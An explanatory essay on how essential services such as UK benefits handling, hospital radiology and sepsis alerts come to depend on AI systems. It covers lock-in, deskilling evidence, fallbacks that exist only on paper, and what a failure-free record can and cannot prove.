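# How societies come to accept dependence on AI in essential services, and what can interrupt it

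## What dependence on AI in an essential service means

An essential service is one whose loss quickly harms people's health, safety, income or legal rights. Examples include hospital care, benefit payments, card payments, electricity and air traffic control. For some years, the organisations that run these services have been adding artificial intelligence (AI), which is software that learns patterns from data and uses them to classify, predict or write. A hospital may use it to read X-rays, a bank to stop suspicious payments, and a benefits office to sort the post. Some of these systems remain peripheral, and staff could switch them off with little trouble. Others become part of how the service runs, which makes it much harder to ask whether the service should use them at all.

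An organisation *uses* an AI system when people or other software act on its output. It *depends* on the system when the service would fail, or become much worse, if someone took the system away. A radiologist who reads every scan herself and then looks at a second opinion from software uses that software but does not depend on it, because she could do her job almost as well tomorrow without it. The difference is usually the *fallback*, a staffed and practised way of providing the service without the AI system. Written instructions do not count as a fallback if nobody has the time or recent practice to follow them.

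*Verification* is evidence from someone other than the seller that the system does its task well enough where staff use it. Dependence is unverified if that evidence is missing, and harmful if the system is known or has been shown to injure people, even if it also brings benefits. A *claim of necessity* is the assertion that nobody could provide the service without the system. The assertion may be true or false, and sometimes it is true only because of earlier choices. For example, after a town's last bank branch closes, residents can truthfully say that they need online banking.

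### Twenty-five thousand letters a day

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits and state pensions. Much of the post it receives does not come on its own forms, and it calls this post whitemail. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a transparency record the DWP published on GOV.UK in November 2025, describes two AI tools that go through about 25,000 of these documents a day.

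After the mail unit has scanned a letter, software converts the image to text, including any handwriting, and removes personal details. The department then uses BART, a language model released by Facebook's AI researchers, to check the text for eight kinds of vulnerability, including financial hardship, domestic abuse, and suicide and self-harm. BART was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so the software rewrites each label as a claim, such as "the writer is in financial hardship", and the model estimates how well the letter supports it. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the letter goes on a daily list. A letter that isn't flagged goes to the second tool, which gives it one of nine topic labels, such as a change of address, so that it reaches the right benefit team.

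An analytics team then checks the list, which holds document numbers instead of names, and passes cases to the benefit teams or to specialist support. Staff can call up the original letter, and they decide whether to step in. The model affects which letters staff read first, but it has no part in deciding who gets a benefit or how much. In *AI as Infrastructure*, an essay on his sociology site last updated in August 2026, Karl Thompson points out that this ordering matters to the person who wrote the letter but doesn't count as a decision, so that person has nothing to appeal against.

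By the department's account, the letters would still get an answer without the model, since the scanner is a new and additional service and existing casework continues. But finding vulnerable people would take longer. The best indication of how much longer is a letter from the Department for Work and Pensions (2024) to three members of the House of Lords, in which the minister, Viscount Younger of Leckie, wrote that finding vulnerable people in the post "now takes a day rather than weeks". He gave no measurements, but a delay of weeks is serious for someone who has written about suicide.

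### Three questions that people run together

Is the system relied on? Does it work? Could the service do without it? An official who answers the first often seems to have answered all three, since it is natural to assume that a large organisation would not lean on something that fails, or on something it could drop. Another DWP tool shows how far apart the answers can lie. From July 2020 the department used a text-matching program to translate the medical conditions that people typed into an online claim for sickness benefit into entries on an official list. Lianne Anderton, a delivery lead in the department's automation unit, gave the results in a slide presentation. The program had processed 735,000 cases and saved 40,000 hours of work, and it was right 35% of the time. It had matched "complex PTSD" to "coma" and a torn shoulder tendon to "termination of pregnancy". Staff corrected the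 other 65% by hand. So the department relied on the program for years, the program mostly did not work, and the service could evidently have managed without it, because staff were already doing most of the matching. (A language model later raised the accuracy to 87%, by the department's own count.)

The department certainly uses the letter scanner. The Independent reported in January 2025 that it was still in service and that benefit claimants were not told about it. It is harder to establish whether the scanner works. In *Breaking new ground on welfare reform*, a speech from May 2024, Mel Stride, then Work and Pensions Secretary, said that the technology "massively outperforms human beings". That is easy to believe of its speed, but there is little published evidence about its accuracy. The developers tested the model on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available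 examples and two real letters. Once it was running under controlled conditions, staff reviewed its output daily and adjusted the thresholds.

The department says it measured precision, the share of flagged letters that deserve a flag, and recall, the share of letters deserving a flag that get one. It reports stable performance but publishes no figure for either. Recall matters most here because a missed letter joins the ordinary queue, and nobody can find it by checking the flagged ones. Finding missed letters requires reading a sample of those the model did not flag, and the department does not state whether its reviewers did this. It lists an assessment by the Government Internal Audit Agency but does not include the findings. The scanner may well be good, but an outsider cannot tell from this record.

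On the third question, Thompson argues that a triage system becomes "load-bearing" once managers have arranged staffing and targets around it, and that nobody can then switch it off as a test. The department says the old process continues, which counts against his argument in this case, and he offers no staffing figures in response. But the old process took weeks, so the department could probably do without the scanner for answering letters, but not for finding people in crisis within a day.

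### A measure of dependence

Dependence comes in degrees, and a simple measure captures most of what matters: the share of the service's output that is missing one hour, one week and one month after someone withdraws the system. If Q(t) is the output at time t without the system, and Q₀ is the normal output with it, then

loss(t) = 1 − Q(t) / Q₀

A loss of 0 means no dependence at that point, and a loss of 1 means the service has stopped. The first hour shows whether the service fails at once, the week shows whether a fallback exists, and the month shows whether staff can sustain the fallback. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

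| Service, and the output counted | One hour | One week | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter sorting: urgent letters that reach trained staff within two days | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| A bank that screens card payments with AI, with a practised fallback: payments completed | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| The same bank without a fallback | 70% | 60% | 50% |

Letters can wait in a tray, so the first hour does no harm. After a week, the ordinary process has reached few of the urgent letters, and by the end of the month the department has moved some staff across to read them. Assuming two minutes a letter, 25,000 letters take about 830 hours to read, which is full-time work for some 110 people every working day. The bank, by contrast, is disrupted immediately. It holds most payments in the first hour because it cannot screen them, and it recovers only if it can go back to fixed rules and human checks. The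 two versions of the bank therefore look the same in the first hour.

The answer can change completely depending on which output is counted. In late November 2026 a cyber-attack led the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to take several of its online services down. Although this outage did not involve the withdrawal of an AI tool, it shows the problem. LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* gives the department's figure of around 2.5 million regular payments a day, which the department said continued as normal. The loss was therefore nil if measured by regular payments, but total if measured by online identity checks for new Universal Credit claims. New claimants had to prove who they were by phone or at a Jobcentre, and the online checks were still unavailable after the main platform returned on 2 December. In its public statement, *Temporary disruption to some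 DWP online services*, the department promised to backdate claims where appropriate and to help urgent cases by telephone.

So the department had a fallback, at least for a short outage. A year earlier, in *Department for Work and Pensions*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Andrew Western (2025) had said only that contingency plans and "alternative methods" existed. He did not say who would carry them out or for how long. In January 2026, TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims* reported that the department was seeking a supplier, for up to £23.4 million, of a conversational AI system for its telephone lines, which would route callers and divert some of them to self-service. If it goes ahead, the telephone fallback for one system will depend partly on another, and a test that withdraws one system at a time would not reveal this dependence.

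### Weizenbaum's argument

The table is also limited because it shows the size of a loss but not how the service became exposed to it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, took up that question in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He had become famous, to his own discomfort, for Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Nicholas Carr quotes the central passage in *Eliza's World* (2008).

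Weizenbaum argued that once people have tied a component into enough parts of a structure, they cannot remove it without wrecking the whole. He admitted that this was nearly a tautology, but thought it worth stating as a reminder that bringing computers into a human activity may be an irreversible commitment. He also claimed that post-war society did not need the computer to survive. In his account, American government, business and industry embraced it uncritically, and so made it essential to society's survival "in the form that the computer itself had been instrumental in ...".

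The argument depends on that last phrase, which separates two ways a component can be indispensable. A component is indispensable by nature if nobody could do the job without it under any arrangement. Weizenbaum (1972) accepts in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* that such cases exist, and gives space travel as an example. A component is indispensable by integration if people once did the job without it, or could have, but no longer can because they have rebuilt everything else around it. The two look the same on the day of a failure, so telling them apart requires knowing how the service ran before and what it would take to run it that way again.

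The historical claim is open to doubt because nobody can test how the post-war decades would have gone without computers. Weizenbaum's own emphasis had also shifted. In 1972 he wrote that computers had affected society far less than the press supposed, and he made fun of essays claiming that the social order would have collapsed without them. The distinction is easier to apply to a single service. The DWP handled letters before it had the scanner, so the scanner cannot be indispensable by nature for that task. But the department had not been picking out the urgent letters within a day, although enough readers could have done so. Here the AI system set a new standard of service, and people may come to count on that standard before anyone has worked out how to meet it another way.

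Kevin Kelly, a founding figure at *Wired* magazine, objected to Carr's argument by replacing "computer" with "printing" throughout Weizenbaum's passage. It read just as well, and would have with "writing" or "the alphabet" too. Societies reorganised themselves around each of these technologies, could not go back, and in Kelly's view came out better. He is right that irreversibility alone is no reason for alarm. But centuries of use have shown the value of his examples, while it is still unclear whether many AI systems do their job. Thompson adds that railways and power grids took so long to build that people had years to object and legislate, whereas a government department can buy software and reorganise a service around it within one financial year.

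### How far AI has entered

About a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service now involve AI assistance, according to government figures that Thompson cites. He also reports that the Government Digital Service counted 59 published transparency records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the twelve months after publication became mandatory for central government. Nobody knows what share of the tools in use these records cover, because departments compile the lists themselves. Records can also appear late. The one on the letter scanner appeared some twenty months after Viscount Younger described the tool in use.

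The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is still expanding its use of AI. Its *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a related tool that flags online messages suggesting a risk of harm, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported in 2026 on the trial of a model that picks out claims for staff to review. All these figures and examples show that AI is used, but not how much the services depend on it. Hospitals that use AI assistance on a third of their X-rays could depend on it heavily or hardly at all, according to whether they still have enough radiologists to read those X-rays without it.

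### From adoption to necessity

An AI system goes from being used to being called necessary in four steps. First, a service adopts it, often as an ordinary purchase that nobody debates. Second, the service loses the ability to return to the older method, as staff leave, lose practice or never learn it. Third, criticism weakens. In 1972, Weizenbaum described how people who might have asked "Do we need these things?" instead ask how to make them safe. Fourth, people claim that the system is necessary, which by then may be true.

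Services can stop at any point along this route. The DWP dropped two other AI projects that it had promoted alongside the letter scanner, one to summarise evidence for disability benefit decisions and one to advise job coaches. With the scanner, the department has clearly taken the first step but, by its own account, not the second. Stride boasted that the technology does better than people, but did not say that people could no longer do the work. A claim of necessity can also reinforce the earlier steps. Once managers accept that a service cannot run without its AI system, paying staff to stay ready in case it fails looks like waste, and the fallback is easy to cut.

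## How the way back is lost

Organisations usually make an AI system impossible to remove without intending to, through a series of smaller decisions, most of them sensible, that each make it harder to go back. For example, a hospital that buys software to read chest X-rays alongside its radiologists could easily drop the software in the first month.

Then the hospital changes its other systems and routines to fit the software. It adopts the supplier's file format, and so do the neighbouring hospitals that send it patients. It leaves the X-rays that the software marks as probably normal until the afternoon and books more patients in the morning. A year later the finance director notices that five radiologists have left without delaying results, and closes their posts. The remaining radiologists see mostly difficult images and become slower at reading ordinary ones, while the trainees never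 learn to read a full day's worth. Nobody uses the old rota or checklist for second opinions, so the next revision of the staff handbook leaves them out.

Some of these losses take far longer to repair than others. The hospital can convert its files in weeks if it pays someone to do it. Filling five radiologist posts may take years if other hospitals are also hiring. Rebuilding a skill requires someone who still has it and has time to teach it. Written records matter most when no such person is left.

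Switching the software off repairs none of these things. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how staff go on using the system's categories as informal good practice, its past outputs stay in the files as if they were facts, and managers still expect its speed. Frimpong's evidence does not fully support this list. One of his examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon dropped after it had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". He concedes that nobody has documented how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards, so any lasting influence on them is an inference.

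### Why the next organisation follows

One organisation's choice of technology also affects which technology is worth choosing for others. The economist W. Brian Arthur analysed this in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and again in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people choose one after another between rival technologies, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. This can happen because suppliers learn from experience, costs fall with volume, or users benefit from using the same technology as others. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on the economic history site EH.Net, gives the example of railway gauge, which is more valuable to a railway if more of its connecting lines use it.

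Suppose that the human way of doing a job is worth 10 to an organisation, and that an AI system is worth 8, plus 0.5 for each organisation that already has it. With n earlier adopters,

value of the human method = 10

value of the AI system = 8 + 0.5n

Left to themselves, all organisations keep the human method, because 10 is more than 8, so n stays at zero. Now suppose that five of them adopt the AI system, either because a government grant pays them to or because everyone at the last conference was talking about it. The sixth organisation compares 10.5 for AI with 10 for the human method and chooses AI without a grant. For the seventh, the comparison is 11 with 10. Each newcomer has a good reason to choose the system, even though it still does the job worse than people would.

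By then, ending the grant makes no difference. A tax on the AI system would have to exceed 0.5 to change the sixth organisation's choice, and 8 to change the twenty-first's, which illustrates Arthur's conclusion that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo a lock-in. He also found that rational expectations can worsen the problem, because an organisation that expects the AI system to win may adopt it before it is worth having, and so help it to win.

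In the example, the twentieth organisation to adopt the AI system gets 17.5, so adoption does no harm if the human method could never have been worth more than 10. But Arthur let every competing technology improve with adoption, and human methods can improve too, since hospitals that work in the same way can share staff, courses and checklists. If the human method also gains 0.5 for each user, the twentieth organisation to choose it would have got 19.5. The AI system then needs a lead of five adopters over the human method, and once it has that lead, each newcomer ends up 2 worse off than if everyone had chosen the human method.

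This fuller version also shows a weakness in the story. A human method usually starts with nearly all the users, so a worse AI system would need an enormous push to overtake it. Arthur's model fits better where the older method has no supplier to promote it and loses its shared training as organisations stop using it, or where two AI systems are competing and the better one arrives late.

When adopters converge on a few suppliers, they also become exposed to the same failures. Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that when many financial firms build on the same few models, they share a dependency that no single firm can see from its own position or remove with its own controls. In the example, the 0.5 that each adopter adds is a benefit on ordinary days, but when the supplier fails, it reflects how many others are affected too.

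### When success falls as adoption spreads

Arthur assumed that adoption makes a technology better. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, keeps the part of his formula that rewards matching others but lets the quality of the results decline:

U(n) = P(n) / C + rn, where P falls as n rises

U is what a user gets from adopting, P is the quality of the outcome, C is the effort required, and r is the gain from each other adopter. The dilemma is whether to accept the AI's output by default, which Hila calls delegation, or check it first, which Hila calls verification. (This is a narrower sense of verification than independent evidence that a system works.) Delegation keeps C low. But Hila argues that if nearly everyone delegates, undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to recognise them. Careful users cannot keep up with the rest, so they start delegating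 too.

In the earlier example, suppose the part of the AI system's value that comes from doing the job well starts at 8 and falls by 0.2 with each adopter, while the gain from matching others stays at 0.5 per adopter. The total still rises by 0.3 each time, so the AI system overtakes the human method after seven adopters instead of five. With twenty adopters, a newcomer gets 14, of which only 4 comes from doing the job well. If quality fell by 0.6 per adopter instead, the total would shrink and the system would never catch on. The trap therefore arises only when the gain from conformity outweighs the damage to quality. In an essential service, the gain and the damage can also fall to different people. For example, a hospital can benefit from using the same software as its neighbours while its patients get worse readings.

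Hila assumes the decline in quality rather than measuring it. In the paper's equation, quality falls from the first adopter onwards, but in the text it rises at first and falls only beyond a threshold. Full delegation is also only one of three stable outcomes Hila describes. In another, a stubborn minority keeps checking, and in the third, institutions impose rules on disclosure and sources. Hila expects a mixture in which delegation dominates, but the mathematics alone allows any of the three.

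### The endoscopists

Both halves of Hila's assumption can be measured. The best-known attempt to measure the second half, the loss of human ability, comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

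Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how the same doctors perform when the software is off. They used records from four Polish centres that introduced it in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the examination date determined whether the software was running, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors got used to the tool. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

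Before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or 21% in relative terms. The rate fell at all four centres. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have caused the fall. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't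 capture. Budzyń and colleagues also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and they note that the largest falls came at the centres with the highest initial rates, where some decline was likely by chance alone.

Examinations done with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, above the 22.4% without AI in the same months but below the 28.4% from before anyone had the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI because using it had already made the doctors in the comparison group worse. But a change in the patients would also explain why both rates were below the old one. Examinations without AI found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, after the software was introduced as before (0.063 per examination, compared with 0.062).

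Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Three months is a short time to forget something they had practised for an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that doctors who get used to help become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, their attention could recover soon after the software is removed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that needs no laboratory analysis.

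| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues, who include Yuichi Mori from the Polish study, point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working unaided on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Both results could therefore be right if the effect is temporary.

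The Norwegian trial does not prove safety either. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the doctors had up to two years to improve for other reasons. For the experienced group, the statistical uncertainty still allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, but the long period makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from ordinary learning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning from October 2026, found direct evidence on lost skill in only one study, the Polish one, and treats it as an early signal, which seems fair. The evidence justifies monitoring unaided performance, but not assuming that it will decline.

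### The enrichment paradox

Some researchers have nevertheless built forecasts on such figures. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model a society in which people hand over tasks to AI and forget how to do them. H stands for human capability and D for the share of work delegated, both between 0 and 1, and K for the capability of the AI:

rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

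rate of change of D = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

The first half of the top line represents learning from the tasks people still do themselves, 1 − D, which is faster if they already know something. The second half represents forgetting, which grows with delegation. In the bottom line, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K exceeds H) and when others are delegating. The Greek letters set the speeds, except for ε, a small number that allows people to relearn from almost nothing.

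Better AI makes people delegate more, so they practise less and their skills decline, which makes the AI look better still. In simulations, this loop is harmless at first, but human capability drops sharply once AI capability (K) passes a threshold, which Park and colleagues place at about 0.85. Human capability settles above 0.80 when K is below 0.80, but near 0.59 when K is 0.85, 0.16 when K is 0.90, and 0.05 when K is 0.95. Their paper's title refers to a paradox in ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

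Recovery is slow because learning builds on what people already know. If everyone stopped delegating, a society with half its capability left would relearn about 25 times as fast as one with none, assuming Park and colleagues' value of 0.01 for ε. A larger ε shortens recovery considerably, and they suggest that training programmes, apprenticeships and documentation can raise it. The old checklist that the imagined hospital deleted was documentation of this kind.

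Park and colleagues also simulate a rule that people must do a fixed share of tasks without AI. With K at 0.9, requiring 20% raises capability from 0.159 to 0.305. They describe this as preserving 92% more capability, which is correct but makes the result look better than it is, since 0.305 is still well below 0.5, their threshold for resilience. In their simulations, it takes a 40% requirement to cross that threshold.

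Park and colleagues write that current evidence supports their rates of decay but not the thresholds or the near-irreversible collapse, and they call the critical value a "model-derived hypothesis". Even those rates look less certain than they suggest. They based the medical rate on the Polish study, treating the whole 21% fall as capability lost through 12 weeks of AI use. If the fall came from a change in patients, or from temporary inattention, that rate is wrong, and the Norwegian results give no sign of a similar fall. They likewise set the rates for education, navigation and aviation from a single observation each, and a curve with one adjustable number can always be made to fit one point. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access as the measure of delegation. The fit is close, but they acknowledge that scores may have fallen for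 other reasons. The equations are useful for showing how a gradual improvement in AI could produce a sudden loss, but they don't justify telling a hospital that 20% is the right amount of practice.

### A fallback that exists only on paper

The best source on an organisation that removed its automation is *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), a study of accountants at an IT service firm. Managers there stopped using a program that handled fixed assets, such as buildings and machines that a company keeps for years. The program had apparently worked well, automating both the accounting and the reports. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, one of the researchers, says in iTnews' *AI and skillsets* that once it was gone, the accountants could not complete the task and clients had serious problems.

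Nobody had to notice the loss while the program was running, because the reports kept coming. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conclude that automation played a key part in the accountants' loss of skill, and that removing it exposed the loss. The firm and its staff did find ways to recover, though with difficulty. A case study of one firm and one accounting program cannot show how often this happens. It does show that managers can be wrong about what their own staff can do, even when those staff hold the right job titles.

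Before the removal, a contingency plan for that firm could truthfully have said that qualified accountants would take over. Many fallbacks probably exist only in this sense. The imagined hospital's plan says that radiologists will read all the X-rays themselves if the software fails. When the hospital bought the software, 12 radiologists each read 50 images a day, for a total of 600. The hospital still handles 600 a day, but it now has seven radiologists, who can each read only 40 without the software. Together they can read 280, so the hospital loses 53% of its output. A refresher course would recover the 70 readings lost because the remaining radiologists have slowed down, but not the 250 lost because five posts were closed.

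These numbers are invented, but the distinction between losing staff and losing skills matters for real services. The evidence that experienced people lose their skills quickly is weak and mixed, whereas closing a post removes a person's whole capacity at once. A service worried about its fallback should therefore count its staff before it tests their skills. It can do both at once in a planned withdrawal, when it works without the system for a period to see what it loses.

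A plan also needs a trigger. Shelby describes how an AI system can keep answering promptly while its answers get steadily worse, for instance because a bank's lending model is now used on a different kind of customer. Monitoring that checks only for outages will miss this decline, which the people who used to do the work might have noticed. Shelby also argues that a system can be accurate, fair and well documented and still leave a firm with one supplier and no rehearsed way to carry on.

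### When the staff go first

In the hospital, the software came first and the posts were lost later, but the order can also be reversed. On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable". Keeping a human in the loop means having a person review what an AI system does before or while it does it. K. Sophie Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that he blamed a shortage of resources and contract support after cutbacks, and said that AI tools would have to do the work and report back.

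Rojas wanted AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to have minimal privileges. He thought they should run without a person only where the agency had analysed its networks, separated off a protected zone and set up continuous monitoring. Those are sensible limits on the damage an agent can do, but they don't replace someone who can tell whether it did the job correctly. Rojas argued that nobody was left to review the agents' work, and did not claim that they had become good enough to need no review.

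This was one official's view, and at the same event Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of human review. But it shows how a claim that AI is necessary can become true without any progress in AI. The department loses staff, the remaining staff cannot review the work, and unsupervised software becomes the only affordable way to get it done. To restore review, the department would then have to ask for new posts to check a system that already appears to work without supervision.

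### Skills nobody needs

Many would object that people have always lost skills to machines and were mostly right to let them go. Few accountants can still add long columns of figures in their heads as fast as their predecessors could, and their clients are no worse off. Time saved on one skill can also go into another. Park and colleagues tested this by extending their model to two skills. They found that people who put the time they save on the first into the second end up slightly more capable overall, as long as AI is good at only one of the two.

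Esko Penttinen, a co-author of the study of the accountants, accepts most of this. In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, he writes that organisations must let go of obsolete skills to benefit from a technology. He sees a problem when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to take over if the automation fails. The accountants were in that position because they still owed their clients the reports.

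Penttinen's condition is a practical way to sort skills. If a calculator breaks, an accountant picks up another one, and nobody needs to do the sums by hand. If software that reads X-rays fails across a region because the hospitals share a supplier, there may be no replacement, and patients will still be waiting. The ability to read an ordinary X-ray is therefore essential on a few days even if it is obsolete on most, and radiologists also need it to recognise when the software is wrong. Keeping the skill in practice costs money every year, so a service has to decide which skills are worth paying for, and deciding is much cheaper while the people who have them are still on the staff.

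## How reliance runs ahead of proof

The imagined hospital could have tested the software on its own patients' X-rays before closing five radiologist posts. Services often skip this test, or put it off until they have already reorganised around the system. The evidence is expensive and hard to get, and the system seems to work in the meantime, so managers can end up without proof even though few decide outright to do without it.

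The seller usually holds most of the evidence. It knows which patients' data the model was trained on and how the model did in every test, while the buyer sees only the results the seller chose to publish. Even a complete and honest account would describe other hospitals, where the patients may be younger and the scanners newer.

A local test can take a lot of staff time. Suppose a hospital buys software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and wants to know what share of cases it catches. If the true share is about 80%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 250 confirmed cases. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, staff must review about 3,500 records to find them. At ten minutes a record, that is nearly 600 hours, or about four months of one person's work, and the result applies only to the version they tested. Other hospitals would also benefit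 from the result, so each has a reason to wait for another to do the test.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis prediction model from Epic, whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, when very little independent evidence about the model had been published. It recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

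Wong and colleagues measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Epic had reported figures between 76% and 83%, but they found 63%. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the hospital stays that involved sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). It raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. It flagged only 183 cases of sepsis that doctors had not already treated with antibiotics in good time.

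The study covered only one medical centre, and Epic objected that Wong and colleagues had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That may be a fair defence of the software, but it implies that a hospital could not rely on the published figures without first doing that tuning. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 67% therefore describes a version that Epic has replaced, and is little evidence of how many cases the current one misses.

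Many US hospitals test predictive models locally, but roughly four in ten of those using the models did not report checking whether they were accurate for their own patients. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias. These figures are self-reported, and a yes could mean anything from a thorough study to a quick check.

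### Errors that stay out of sight

A hospital normally learns within days which of its patients had sepsis. Other services may never learn the right answer, particularly when the AI system determines which cases people check. If a tax office examines only the returns its model flags, it will find the honest taxpayers who were wrongly flagged but not the cheats the model missed. The UK benefits department has the same problem with letters that its scanner fails to flag.

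People also miss errors in plain view. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that people may accept what a system produces when checking it takes more time or concentration than they have. Fluent, confident wording makes this more likely, because readers take it as a sign of accuracy.

Ibrahim and colleagues also used three language models to identify which of 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents involved people relying on a system without adequate checking. The number of such incidents grew between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, but their share of the total stayed fairly steady. The increase therefore doesn't show that people have become more careless, though the data can't rule that out, because an error enters the database only if somebody notices and reports it.

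### What a quiet record proves

Suppose a service has used an AI system on 300 independent cases and has seen no failures. Its manager may conclude that the system is safe. Statisticians would ask how high the failure rate could be without making such a clean run too surprising to believe. If p is the chance of failure in each case, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5%, the usual cut-off, gives

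(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a system has handled about 300 cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the record cannot rule out 1%, which would mean 10,000 errors in a million cases.

A record without failures is still useful evidence. A system that failed in 5% of cases would have only about one chance in five million of getting through 300 cases without a failure, so the manager can safely rule out a failure rate that high. But it is a mistake to treat the same record as proof that there are no rare failures, which may be the ones that matter once a whole country uses the system.

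The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. If staff notice only a share d of failures, 300 cases with no noticed failure put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of noticed failures, and the bound on all failures rises to 1% divided by d. The table compares a service whose staff notice every failure with one whose staff notice one in five.

| Cases without a noticed failure | Possible errors per million if staff notice all | Possible errors per million if staff notice one in five |
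|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 500 |

Even a long record without reported errors is no evidence that an AI system is reliable if staff notice none of its errors. A service cannot calculate a bound on the error rate unless it knows what share of errors its staff notice, and it can find that out only by checking cases that looked fine.

Similar cases weaken the record too. If the 300 cases came in 30 batches of ten near-identical forms, the service has in effect tested the system about 30 times, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 1%. If the seller updates the model, much of the earlier record may no longer apply.

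### Normalisation of deviance

NASA's space shuttles had flown 24 times without a disaster when Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. By the same formula, 24 safe flights are compatible with a loss rate as high as 12%. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. But its engineers had evidence besides the number of safe flights. For years, some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets had come back damaged.

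The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), attributes NASA's decision to keep flying to what she calls the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because no disaster has yet followed. The engineers had expected no damage to the rings, so when they found some, they looked for a cause specific to that flight, such as a piece of lint on a ring, and corrected it. They also calculated that a second ring would hold if the first one failed, and so judged the damage acceptable. That judgement became the standard for the next flight. When more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

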